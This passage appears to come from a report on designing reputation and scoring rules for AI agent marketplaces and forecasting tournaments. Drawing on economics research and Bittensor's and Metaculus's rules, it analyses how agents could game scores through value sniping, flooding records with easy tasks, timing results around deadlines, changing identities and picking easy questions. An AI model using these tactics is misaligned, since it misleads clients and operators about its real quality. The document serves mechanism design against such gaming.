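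Fan and colleagues call this value sniping. They simulated a seller with 20 sales, all worth the same except for one expensive item. The probability of cheating on that item rose quickly with its value. The seller was also more likely to cheat if the item came near the end, when reputation no longer mattered much, or near the beginning, when there was still time to rebuild it.

A moving average that adapts faster lowers a seller's score more after each failure, but it also lets the seller recover sooner. When item values varied at random, Fan and colleagues found the least cheating at intermediate speeds, with $\alpha$ between about 0.35 and 0.41 for evenly spread values. An average this fast would be too noisy to be useful for most AI agents. If an honest agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, its score would vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The simulation doesn't have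 this problem because honest sales always get good ratings.

A two-speed average, which rises slowly after good work and falls quickly after bad, worked better. The best settings were $\alpha = 0.15$ after an honest sale and between 0.55 and 0.70 after a dishonest one, which kept cheating below 1.2 sales in 20 on average. This rule also treats honest mistakes as cheating. With $\alpha = 0.60$ after a failure, an agent that always tries its best and succeeds 80% of the time would have an average score of 0.50, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would average 0.83. Clients could learn to interpret these scores, but the scores would no longer be success rates.

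It seems better to make the penalty depend on the value at stake. Fan and colleagues added a deduction proportional to the item's extra value, which greatly reduced value sniping in their simulation. An operator can get a similar effect by weighting each score by the task's price. If a 50-task window contains one $10 task and 49 $1 tasks, failing the $10 task lowers the score by 10/59, or 0.17. The lower score costs the agent about $8.50 over the next 50 $1 tasks, more than the $4 it saved.

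Price weighting makes scores noisier, since one unlucky failure on an expensive task can dominate the record, and it gives agents a reason to decline such tasks. It also works only if the prices are real. *Anduin* tests a rating that counts how much money a provider receives from customers it shares with the buyer. An attacker could take first place for about two cents by setting up a fake customer, making a tiny payment to a provider the buyer already uses, and then paying itself a large sum. In a market where new identities are easy to create, an agent could use the same trick to give itself a high-priced success.

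### Flooding the record with easy tasks

A participant that controls how many tasks it does can take the penalty for a failure on tasks that matter little to it. After failing the ten-dollar task, the agent could take fifty one-cent tasks that it is certain to complete. Under an unweighted 50-task window, the reduced score costs it one cent in total before the failure drops out of the window.

After fifty easy tasks, the moving average still retains $(1-\alpha)^{50}$, or about 13.5%, of the failure's initial effect, but this helps only a little. Fifty easy successes would raise an agent's score from 0.60 to 1.00 under the window and to 0.95 under the moving average. Another fifty would raise the moving average to 0.99. In the dollar example, the moving average leaves about 14 cents of the original one-dollar penalty, far too little to deter the agent from saving four dollars.

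A window measured in days is harder to clear in one burst, because easy successes dilute the failures without pushing them out. Suppose an agent has 10 failures among 50 tasks in the past 30 days, for a score of 0.80. Fifty easy successes would raise the score to 0.90, and 150 in total would raise it to 0.95. That may not be much of an obstacle for an agent that can do hundreds of tasks an hour. The agent can also wait until the failures are more than 30 days old.

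An operator could instead average each day's results and then average the days. Fifty easy tasks in an afternoon would then move a 30-day score by at most 1/30. But ten failures on one day would count no more than a single failure on a day with no other tasks, so an agent could save up its careless work and do it all on the same day.

Shorter memories generally make flooding cheaper. Xiong and colleagues give a formula for the number of top ratings needed to raise a plain average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to $\tau$, when the highest possible rating is $v_{\max}$:

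$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{v_{\max}-\tau} \right\rceil.$$

If the score is the average of all ratings, an agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 out of 100 needs another 1,000 perfect ratings to reach 90. With a 50-rating window it needs about 25, and with the matching exponential moving average it needs 18. A long record therefore makes it tempting to ease off, but it also means that raising the score again takes much more easy or fake work.

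*A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) shows both sides of this trade-off in a simulated market of 1,000 software agents over six months. A fifth of the agents were scammers, who also bought from one another to inflate their ratings and made ten times as many purchases a day as honest agents. The reputation system weighted ratings by the price paid and blended each day's result with the agent's previous reputation.

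When honest purchases were 100 times as expensive as the scammers' purchases, keeping half of the old reputation each day cut the scammers' profit from 22% of their spending to 12%, and keeping only a tenth cut it to 8 or 9%. When honest purchases were only ten times as expensive, the scammers' greater number of purchases cancelled out the price difference, and keeping less of the old reputation raised their profit. They made 14 to 37% if the system kept a tenth of it, but only about 2% if it kept nine tenths. They also made about 2% without any reputation system, so at best the system did not increase their profit in that market.

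Some tasks should therefore count for less, or not at all. An operator could exclude tasks below a minimum price, limit how much any one client can contribute, or keep separate scores for different levels of difficulty. Separate scores also accommodate honest agents that specialise in easy work, who would have very little record if tasks were weighted by price.

### How long the window should be

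*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies a seller who can get a higher payment now by being dishonest, or build a better reputation and get higher payments later by being honest. Buyers see the seller's average rating over a fixed number of past transactions, called the window. Aperjis and Johari look for the window length that makes honesty the seller's best policy under the widest range of conditions. With a longer window, each bad rating affects the average less but stays in it for longer. They find that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more honest and higher-quality sellers less honest.

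The first effect wouldn't occur if pay were proportional to the score. The total penalty for a failure would then be the same for every window, and any discounting would make it larger under a shorter one. But pay may not be proportional. Suppose clients pay a premium only for a perfect record. One failure then costs the agent the next 10 premiums under a 10-task window and the next 50 under a 50-task window. For a patient agent, the loss is five times as large under the longer window, but for one that discounts each successive task by 10%, it rises only from 6.5 premiums to 9.9.

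The effect on higher-quality sellers could arise if clients tolerate a few bad ratings, as Fan and colleagues assume in their analysis of eBay. Suppose clients treat every score of at least 0.95 as equally good. In a 10-task window, a single failure lowers an agent's score to 0.90, which is below the threshold. A 100-task window allows five failures, and better agents can use more of them for careless work. An agent that fails 1% of the time despite full effort can usually fail about four more tasks through carelessness, while an agent that fails 5% of the time usually can't fail any more.

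An operator also has to consider how well each window predicts future behaviour. *Anduin* tested look-back windows of 15 to 90 days on 813 buyers. The top-ranked provider was the next new one the buyer paid in 12.9% of cases with a 15-day window, 24.7% with 30 days and 22.8% with 90 days. With this sample size, the difference between 30 and 90 days could easily be chance, but 15 days was clearly too short. The chance that the rating placed the buyer's actual choice above a random alternative rose more steadily, from 83% at 15 days to 87% at 90 days.

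They also tried replacing the amount a buyer had paid a provider with the number of different days on which the buyer had paid. This limits what anyone can gain from a burst of payments, and it raised the share of correct first choices from 22.8% to 25.5%. They left it out of their main tests of attack costs because they had no way to put a price on waiting. All these tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether participants would time their work around any of the windows.

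### The rating that draws out the most effort

So far the choice has been between a window and a single moving average. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2020) ask which of all possible ratings would make a worker try hardest.

In the model, a worker's output is the sum of effort, ability and random noise. Ability drifts over time, and neither the worker nor the clients can observe it directly. Clients see only a rating and pay in advance for the output they expect. The worker puts in effort today because good results will make clients think more highly of its ability later.

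The designer has to make the rating informative about ability, or clients will ignore it. But if clients could separate ability from effort perfectly, the worker would have no reason to try, because effort couldn't change their opinion of its ability. The best rating therefore mixes ability and effort in a way that clients can't undo.

Hörner and Lambert prove that this rating is a weighted sum of past results. The weight on a result from $t$ units of time ago is

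$$u(t) = e^{-\kappa t} + \frac{\sqrt r\,(1-\sqrt r)}{\kappa - \sqrt r}\; e^{-rt}.$$

$r$ is the worker's discount rate, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which a statistician trying to estimate current ability would discount old results. $\kappa$ is larger when ability is more changeable or results are less noisy. The first term makes the rating informative, and the second adjusts it to the worker's patience. Each term alone would be an ordinary exponential moving average, but the combined rating is such an average only when $r = 1$ or $r = \kappa^2$.

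The second term can be negative. With $r = 3$ and $\kappa = 4$, a good result raises the rating for about 0.6 units of time and then lowers it. An impatient worker cares little about its ratings far in the future, so clients learn more from older results about the worker's ability than about what motivated it. Subtracting those results makes the rating depend more on recent effort. Hörner and Lambert point out that companies do something similar by judging managers against the previous year's performance.

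They also prove that the best single moving average produces more effort than any fixed window. The table uses their formulas to show how much the choice matters when $\kappa = 4$ and effort costs $A^2/2$. It gives effort as a share of the socially efficient level.

| Rating | Patient worker ($r = 0.5$) | Impatient worker ($r = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed window | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Full record disclosed | 0.67 | 0.43 |
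| Best single moving average | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Best possible rating | 0.69 | 0.46 |

In both cases, switching from the best window to the best moving average raises effort by 7 to 9%, while the best possible rating adds only another 1 or 2%. An operator would probably do better to choose a sensible decay rate than to build the two-part rating, which would also be harder to explain to clients.

The model makes several assumptions that fit agent marketplaces poorly. It assumes that noise is normally distributed, that the rater commits to its formula, and that the worker knows no more about its ability than the rater does. A developer often knows much more about its agent than the rater does, because it can run private tests. The worker in the model also can't choose which tasks to take or how many, and all output has the same value, so neither flooding nor value sniping is possible. Hörner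 and Lambert say their analysis doesn't apply to rankings, so it doesn't cover most leaderboards.

### The missing field evidence

Nobody seems to have measured AI agents gaming a window in a live market, whether by lowering effort after building up a good average or by flooding the window with easy tasks. The closest field study, by Xiong and colleagues, measures fake feedback in the ERC-8004 registries. The registries' built-in summary is a plain average with no window, and most agents have so few ratings that flooding takes little effort. Rated agents had a mean of 2.0 to 6.8 ratings on the three blockchains. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, one extra perfect rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90, and 68 to 88% of agents needed five or fewer to reach that score.

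Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if their accounts' money could be traced to the same original source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

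These records can't show whether the agents became careless. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a fall in an agent's ratings might reflect worse work or a hostile reviewer, or it might mean nothing.

A marketplace that keeps task logs could look for both exploits. It could compare each agent's success rate on expensive and cheap tasks of similar difficulty, and check whether agents take more easy tasks soon after a failure than at other times. To test whether that timing is strategic, it could change the window length for a random group of agents and see whether the timing of their easy tasks also changes.

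## Period ends, resets and new identities

A failure reduces an agent's pay only while it stays on the record, so a reset cuts the link between what the agent does now and its score afterward. With a 50-task window and one-dollar tasks, a failure normally costs a dollar in later pay. If the operator wipes all scores ten tasks later, the failure costs only 20 cents, or 33 cents under the matching moving average. A failure on the last task before the reset costs nothing.

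Resets can happen when the operator ends a scoring period and starts a new one, or when a participant drops its old name and registers a new one. Operators can redesign period resets fairly easily, but new identities are harder to deal with because the operator usually doesn't know that the newcomer has taken part before.

### A bonus above a quarterly threshold

Suppose a marketplace pays $500 to every agent that successfully completes at least 100 tasks in a quarter. An agent has time for 20 more tasks in the final week. It normally succeeds at 70% of tasks. Checking its work more carefully raises that to 90% but costs $5 a task, or $100 for the week. The extra checking is worth $500 times the increase in the agent's chance of getting the bonus.

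| Successes before the final week | Chance of bonus, ordinary work | Chance of bonus, extra checking | Value of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 80 | 0.1% | 12% | $60 |
| 83 | 11% | 87% | $380 |
| 86 | 61% | 99.8% | $195 |
| 90 | 98% | 100% | $9 |

Checking benefits the agents on 83 and 86 but not the others. The agent on 75 can't reach 100, so it stops trying. The agent on 90 will almost certainly get the bonus even without checking. A client who hires an agent in the last week therefore gets careful work only if that agent is near the threshold.

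The agent can also move results from one quarter to another. Suppose that on the last day it has completed ten tasks successfully but not yet submitted them. If it has 94 successes on record, it should submit six and save four for the next quarter. If it already has 100, or has only 80, it should save all ten, because they can't affect this quarter's bonus and will give it a head start on the next. An agent with 94 successes and nothing saved should instead rush through any easy tasks it had planned for the following week.

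### Field evidence from people

The evidence on such deadlines comes from companies and public agencies, so it concerns people, not AI agents. *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts* (Oyer, 1998) found in US data from 1985 to 1992 that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so this pattern can be separated from the ordinary calendar cycle. It fits the way firms pay salespeople and executives, whose rewards often jump at an annual target. But the rise before the deadline could come from extra effort as well as from orders moved up from the next fiscal year.

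Job-training agencies could choose more directly when a result counted. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme, agencies earned additions to their budgets for good results. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes the rules in 16 states from 1987 to 1989. One main measure was the share of trainees leaving the programme between 1 July and 30 June who had a job on the day they officially left. Agencies usually had to beat a numerical standard, adjusted for local conditions, to qualify for an award. In 1987 the average award was 7% of an agency's budget, and the largest was 57%.

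Agencies had some discretion over the official leaving date. For example, an agency with a standard of 60% that has released 90 trainees by June, 55 of them with jobs, has a rate of 61%. Ten more trainees have finished their courses but have no work. If the agency releases them in June, its rate falls to 55% and it loses the award. If it waits until July, it keeps the award. An agency that has placed only 40 of its 90 trainees will miss the standard either way, so it does better to release all ten in June and keep them out of next year's rate.

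In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied agencies that reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. They asked whether this was only an accounting trick or took staff time away from useful work, and found that it harmed the organisation's real goal. In their 2011 chapter, they caution that earlier studies, including their own, relied on federal guidelines, which gave an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of the incentives each state had set up.

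### Why linear pay removes the gain

A constant payment per unit of output gives the participant nothing to gain by moving results across a date. Suppose an agent produces $y_1$ in the first quarter and $y_2$ in the second, and each quarter pays a fixed amount $a$ plus $b$ per unit. If it moves $m$ units from the first quarter to the second, it earns

$$a + b(y_1 - m) + a + b(y_2 + m) = 2a + b(y_1 + y_2),$$

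which is what it would have earned anyway. The rate $b$ has to be the same in both quarters. A participant that prefers money sooner will still submit a little earlier, but this rarely hurts anyone.

Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 paper, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gives conditions under which a linear scheme is optimal. In their model, a worker adjusts effort continuously while seeing the results so far. Effort raises average output, and random noise of constant size is added to the total. The worker's attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth, and the cost of effort can be expressed in money. The worker therefore faces the same problem at every moment, regardless of past results, and the employer wants the same effort throughout. A constant rate per unit of output achieves this, whereas a threshold would make effort depend on how close the worker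 was to it, as in the table above. The theorem doesn't cover participants that can choose how risky their work is, because the worker in the model controls only average output.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) came close to testing this. They persuaded a drug company in an emerging market to change how it paid the sales teams in 458 territories, and followed monthly sales for 18 months on either side of the change in October 2008. Under the old plan, a team earned a bonus of about 2.5% of its quarterly quota if it reached the quota. Under the new plan, it earned 8.33% of all sales above a lower quota, initially set at 70% of the old one. A team that exactly reached the old quota would have earned the same under either plan.

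Kishore and colleagues distinguished moved sales from extra effort by looking at the month after a quarter ended. Sales should drop below normal that month if a team pulled orders forward, but not if it only worked harder in the last month of the quarter. The table converts their estimates to percentages, measured roughly against the middle month of a quarter.

| Sales after two months, as a share of the quota | Bonus: last month | Bonus: next month | Commission: last month | Commission: next month |
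|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota already met | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| Two thirds or more | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| One third to two thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
| Less than one third | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus, teams that had already met their quota sold a third less in the last month of the period and made up the difference in the next month. Teams with no realistic chance of a bonus also held back sales, but later made up only about two thirds of the shortfall. Under the commission, no change in the following month was statistically significant at the 5% level, and sales per person rose by about 24%.

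The company had no comparison group, and the new quotas were easier to reach, so the change of plan may not explain the whole improvement. The commission also reduced visits to doctors, which the company valued for the longer term, from 10.1 to 7.9 a day, while visits to pharmacies, which led directly to sales, rose from 4.9 to 6.7.

The new plan was not fully linear either, since sales below the quota earned no commission. A team with a quota of 70 that expected to sell 60 in each of two quarters would earn no commission. If it moved 40 from one quarter to the other, it would sell 20 and 100, and earn commission on 30. Almost no such shifting occurred, which suggests that the incentive was too weak or the orders were too hard to move. Kishore and colleagues mention an earlier study by Steenburgh of office-equipment sales, where long negotiations made orders difficult to reschedule and no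 timing games appeared. An AI agent that can hold a finished task for a day without penalty could shift results between periods much more easily than either sales force.

Operators who use averages can still reward strategic timing, because a result changes an average less when the period includes more results. Even if the training agencies had received money in proportion to their annual employment rate, with no threshold, they could have gained by releasing jobless trainees in a year when many others were leaving, since each failure would have lowered the rate by less. Paying a fixed amount per trainee placed would have removed this incentive, but it would also have rewarded agencies for taking on more trainees who were easy to place.

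### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

Linear pay doesn't help when a participant can escape a bad record by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick modelled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each can see the history attached to the other's name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If players treated newcomers as well as established cooperators, a player could cheat and then avoid punishment by changing its name.

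Newcomers must therefore do worse than established players. In one stable arrangement, established players may cheat newcomers without losing their good standing, and a newcomer who puts up with this becomes established. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players can change names at will, no other arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, since nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names.

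A simple version shows how large the cost has to be. Let $F$ be the entry fee, and let a newcomer earn $d$ less per task than an established agent for its first $n$ tasks. Let $g$ be the most an established agent can gain by cheating once and dropping its name. Leaving aside any preference for earlier money, re-entry doesn't pay if

$$F + nd \ge g.$$

An honest agent also pays $F + nd$, but only once. Suppose it earns 60 cents a task after costs. The table shows how much of its profit it would lose if the operator set the cost of a new name just high enough to deter cheating.

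| Largest gain from cheating once | Profit lost over 10 tasks | Over 100 tasks | Over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 67% | 7% | 0.7% |
| $40 | more than all of it | 67% | 7% |

The burden is trivial for an agent that will do a thousand small jobs but prohibitive for one that expects to do ten. It also depends on the most tempting task in the market, so a few expensive tasks can price out agents that never intended to take them. An operator could put expensive tasks in a separate market with a higher fee.

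Entry fees and distrust of newcomers can deter re-entry equally well, but distrust wastes more because clients turn away newcomers who would have done good work. A fee goes to the operator, who can use it to lower charges for everyone. However, a newcomer must pay the fee before it has earned any money.

### Bittensor's rules for entry and removal

Bittensor both charges newcomers a fee and gives them some protection. The network consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. According to Bittensor's mining guide, a typical subnet has 256 slots. Validators, who score the work, can hold up to 64 of them, and miners hold the rest. Participants pay a nonrefundable registration fee, which rises after each successful registration and then decays, staying between a floor and a ceiling set for each subnet.

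When all the slots are full, a new registration removes an existing participant. According to Bittensor's *immunity_period*, the software removes the lowest earner among those who registered at least 4,096 blocks ago, which is about 13.7 hours at the default settings. If two participants tie, the one that registered earlier goes first. Newer participants are protected unless removing an older one would leave ten or fewer unprotected participants. In that case, the software removes the lowest-earning newcomer instead. The subnet owner never loses their slot.

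These rules would reward several timing strategies. The strategies below are inferred from the rules and are not evidence that any miner uses them.

The simplest tactic is to wait until registration is cheap. A participant gains by waiting as long as the price is falling faster than the participant could earn if registered. If many participants do this, registrations will come in bursts soon after the price gets low. An established miner with poor earnings then has a reason to work hardest at those times, because low earnings put it at risk of removal only when somebody registers.

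A second strategy is to enter, collect payments while protected, and enter again after removal. Protection covers only the miner's slot, so a miner with terrible scores earns almost nothing during the 13.7 hours it lasts. The strategy pays only if validators are slow to recognise bad work or the entry fee is very low. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the network settles payments every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes, so a newcomer gets about eleven settlements before its protection ends.

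Repeated entry also drives up the price. If each registration multiplies the price by $m$ and the price halves every $h$ hours, a participant that returns after $\tau$ hours pays

$$P_{\text{next}} = P \cdot m \cdot 2^{-\tau/h}.$$

Suppose $m = 1.5$ and a participant re-registers every 13.7 hours while nobody else registers. If the price halves every 12 hours, it falls by about a third from one entry to the next. If it halves every 48 hours, it rises by 23% each time, and repeated entry soon becomes too expensive. The subnet owner sets both $m$ and the halving time, so the same rules can discourage re-entry on some subnets but not others.

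The tie rule gives miners a small additional reason to register again. Among miners earning nothing, the oldest loses its slot first, so such a miner can delay its removal by re-registering. The opposite rule seems worse, because it would let old miners earning nothing stay while newer ones lost their slots.

A participant could also crowd out established miners by registering many new ones. If protected newcomers held 200 of the 256 slots, the next registration would remove the lowest earner among the other 56 or so, even if it earned more than every newcomer. According to Bittensor's documentation, heavy registration can leave most of a subnet immune. Rising fees make a deliberate attack expensive. With a 5% increase per registration, ignoring decay, the 200th would cost more than 16,000 times as much as the first. But the fee may reach its ceiling long before then, so a low ceiling would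 weaken this defence.

Removing the lowest earner may also not reliably remove the worst miner, because low earnings may be a poor sign of bad work. In 6.7 million daily records that Lui and Sun collected from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with the amount of currency they had staked, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with "trust", a score reflecting validators' opinion of their work. Some of the correlation with stake may arise because miners who earn more have more to stake. The network also changed its reward system just after the data end.

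Daily records are too coarse to test the strategies above, because a newcomer's protection lasts less than a day. A test would need hourly earnings data and a way to link registrations made by the same owner.

### Giving newcomers a chance

An operator who doesn't charge a fee has to decide what score to show for an agent with no history. The starting score acts as a floor, as Entangle's 0.50 does for reliability, because an agent that falls below it can start over under a new name. A lower starting score makes a new name less attractive, but clients may then never hire honest newcomers, leaving them no way to improve their scores.

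CoArena, the proposed arena for computer-using agents, avoids most of this problem by withholding a full rating until a new agent has 30 rated comparisons. While an agent is provisional, the board shows only a running estimate, with an uncertainty interval as wide as the whole scale. Kovuru and Jannu say that a newcomer never gets a starting score that presents it as average, but the running estimate in their simulation starts at 1,000, the middle of the scale. Readers can at least see from the wide interval that they shouldn't rely on that estimate.

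The arena also helps newcomers by testing them more often. It gives an agent that has had $n$ comparisons a selection weight of $1/\sqrt{n+4}$, so a new agent is five times as likely to be picked as one with 96 comparisons. This does little harm when comparisons are unpaid. In a market, the same rule would give newcomers extra paid work, and an agent could get that work again by changing its name.

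Thirty comparisons are enough to screen out the luckiest newcomers, but the resulting rating is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 63 points against equally strong opponents. A developer who entered five identical agents under different names could expect the highest-rated one to finish its provisional period about 74 points too high. Requiring 300 comparisons would cut that expected error to about 23 points, but honest newcomers would wait ten times as long for a rating.

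Kovuru and Jannu also keep the comparisons of agents that leave the board, so a participant can't erase its effect on opponents' ratings by withdrawing. This doesn't attach the old losses to a replacement agent, because that would require identifying the two as having the same owner.

Overlapping scoring periods help newcomers who miss the start of one. A forecasting bot that joins a four-month tournament after three months has little chance of catching up on total score. If a new four-month season began every month, a new bot would wait at most a month for a fair start. Splitting the prize money among the overlapping seasons would also weaken the incentive to move results across any one deadline, though there would be more deadlines. But participants could enter every season under different names and abandon the entries that start badly, which is another form of best-of-N selection.

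A refundable deposit treats honest newcomers better than a fee does. The operator holds $g$ dollars and returns them when the agent leaves in good standing, so an honest agent loses only the use of the money, while a cheat loses the whole deposit each time. But the operator must be able to tell cheating from ordinary failure, or agents that attempt difficult tasks will lose their deposits too.

Friedman and Resnick proposed another solution, in which a trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace. The pseudonym can hide its owner's identity, and honest newcomers are no longer treated worse because they might be returning cheats. Metaculus's limit of one prize-eligible bot per user follows the same principle. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the developer, since anyone can copy an agent. A developer who can cheaply set up another company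 can still get a second pseudonym.

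## Choosing when to forecast and which questions to answer

A forecasting bot that joins a season on time and keeps one name can still choose when it forecasts and which questions it answers. Either choice can improve its score without making it a better forecaster, even under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports.

### Why a proper rule is not enough

The usual rule for yes/no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports probability $p$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is $(p-o)^2$. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$, its expected score is

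$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{misreporting}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reporting $p = q$ removes the first part, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. No report can change the second part, which is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. But the proof assumes that the question and the day are fixed, and a forecaster who chooses them can look for cases with little uncertainty left.

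Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and a forecaster's expected score (lower is better) falls linearly from 0.25 on the first day to 0.05 on the last as news comes in. Forecasting throughout gives an average of 0.15. If the average begins with the first forecast, waiting until day 80 lowers it to 0.07, even though the forecaster's ability is the same. If the operator instead counts each silent day as 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, waiting until day 80 gives $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.07 = 0.214$, and the forecaster does best to start at once.

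The table adds another way to treat silent days, which is to give the forecaster the crowd's score for each of them.

| First forecast | Average starts with first forecast | Silent days count as 0.25 | Silent days get the score of a crowd that is 0.02 better | Silent days get the score of a crowd that is 0.02 worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Day 20 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.154 |
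| Day 50 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| Day 80 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.134 | 0.166 |

Much of the research on human forecasters has used the scoring rule that rewards delay. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) list 22 studies, 19 of which averaged scores starting from each person's first forecast. They point out that this lets people score better by waiting for more information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that the Brier scores of both language models and prediction-market prices generally improved as a question neared its end. These findings are good evidence that waiting improves scores under such a rule, but they don't show how many forecasters wait on purpose.

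### Filling in the silent days

The other three studies used the mean daily Brier score, which covers every day the question was open and uses the crowd's average forecast for the days before a person's first forecast. Schuler and colleagues say people can still gain by waiting, because the crowd usually improves over time. But as the last two columns of the table show, a forecaster gains only if the crowd's forecasts on the days it missed were better than its own would have been.

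The Accuracy Score from Cultivate Labs, whose software runs the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, has much the same gap. It adds up a person's daily differences from the median score and divides the total by the number of days the question was open. Days without a forecast add nothing to the total. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) shows that this rewards good forecasters for starting early and bad ones for starting late.

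Their replacement gives every day without a forecast the worst possible error, which is four times the error of a 50% forecast. That would certainly end the delay, but mostly because people would enter 50% on the first day and come back later.

The 2025 paper recommends a time-weighted Brier score instead, in which later errors count for more because forecasting is easier by then. Schuler and colleagues compared several rules on 414,168 scores from 9,694 people in a four-year geopolitical tournament. One reason they prefer linear weights is that these give "superforecasters", the top 2% in earlier rounds, better scores than the other rules do. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since researchers had picked the superforecasters by their Brier scores. Giving later days more weight also makes early forecasts less valuable. In the 100-day example, with silent days counted as 0.25, missing the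 first 20 days worsens the score by 0.004 under equal weights but only 0.001 under weights that rise linearly from zero.

The 2020 note also proposes item-response models, a method from educational testing for comparing people who faced questions of different difficulty. Such a model estimates each person's skill and each question's difficulty together. Earlier versions could account for the timing of only one forecast per question, but the proposed version also handles updates. An accurate forecast made three months ahead can then count as stronger evidence of skill than the same forecast made the day before. The method seems better suited to research than to prizes, because participants can't easily work out how a forecast will change their estimated skill, and the estimate isn't automatically proper.

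### Answering only the easy questions

Choosing questions works the same way as choosing days. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is below one half, should answer only questions whose probability is below $p$ or above $1-p$. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 has $p = 0.1$, so it should skip every question between 10% and 90%, even if it knows the exact probability. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen its average, because even the favourable outcome gives a score above 0.09.

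Scoring forecasters against the crowd removes the uncertainty that all of them share, but it creates a different reason to skip questions. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, its lead over the crowd is only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to lead by more than 0.05 on average, so answering this question correctly would lower their average.

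Adding up the leads instead of averaging them solves this problem, but it also rewards people who have nothing to contribute. The Brier score of the crowd's average forecast is never worse than the average of its members' scores, because squared error is convex. Someone who knows nothing about a question therefore does better by copying the crowd than by leaving it blank. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a new user who copied the median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months.

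One proposal is to require everyone to answer every question. Another is to fill in the crowd's median wherever a person has not answered, then average over all questions. Under the second, forecasters gain nothing extra by copying the median, but they also gain nothing extra by being the first to forecast on a question.

### Questions that can end early

Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. These questions can resolve yes early but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. Sempere and Lawsen show that this distorts any score that averages over the time a question was actually open.

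In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question resolves no after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole question. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster that reports $p$ for the first two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected score of

$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\, p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.74$. So someone who believes 10% should report 74%. In general, if the event has probability $q$ and the early stretch is a fraction $f$ of the scheduled length, the best report is

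$$p^* = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}.$$

If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the best forecast to report is 99.86%. They seem to have entered 1 instead of 1% in the formula. The correct input gives 88%, which is still far above the actual 1% chance.

Dividing by the scheduled length, whether or not the question ends early, fixes the problem. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and used a proper rule on its in-house platform. It had raised the issue during the US government tournament that made superforecasters famous, but the other participants voted against a correction.

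It is hard to tell how much the flaw distorted real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high. They doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. A highly ranked forecaster on another site openly described a related motive, writing that a yes would bring a lot of points soon, while a no was likely to take five years, by which time the points would no longer matter. Dividing by the scheduled length doesn't help with participants who expect to leave before the result.

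Early endings also distort leaderboards that update as questions resolve. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that each have a 20% chance of resolving yes within the next ten years. After one year, about two will have resolved, both yes. A forecaster who said 50% on every question will be ahead of one who correctly said 20%, and will probably stay ahead until the remaining questions resolve no in year ten. In its analysis of the first bot tournament, Metaculus therefore left out questions that resolved early until their scheduled date, although its public leaderboard at the time still included them.

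### How Metaculus repaired its tournament rules

Metaculus has dealt with most of these problems in turn. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stands. Participants score zero for the days before their first forecast and for any days between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Scores are based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher is better. In the Baseline version, a 50% forecast on a yes/no question earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100.

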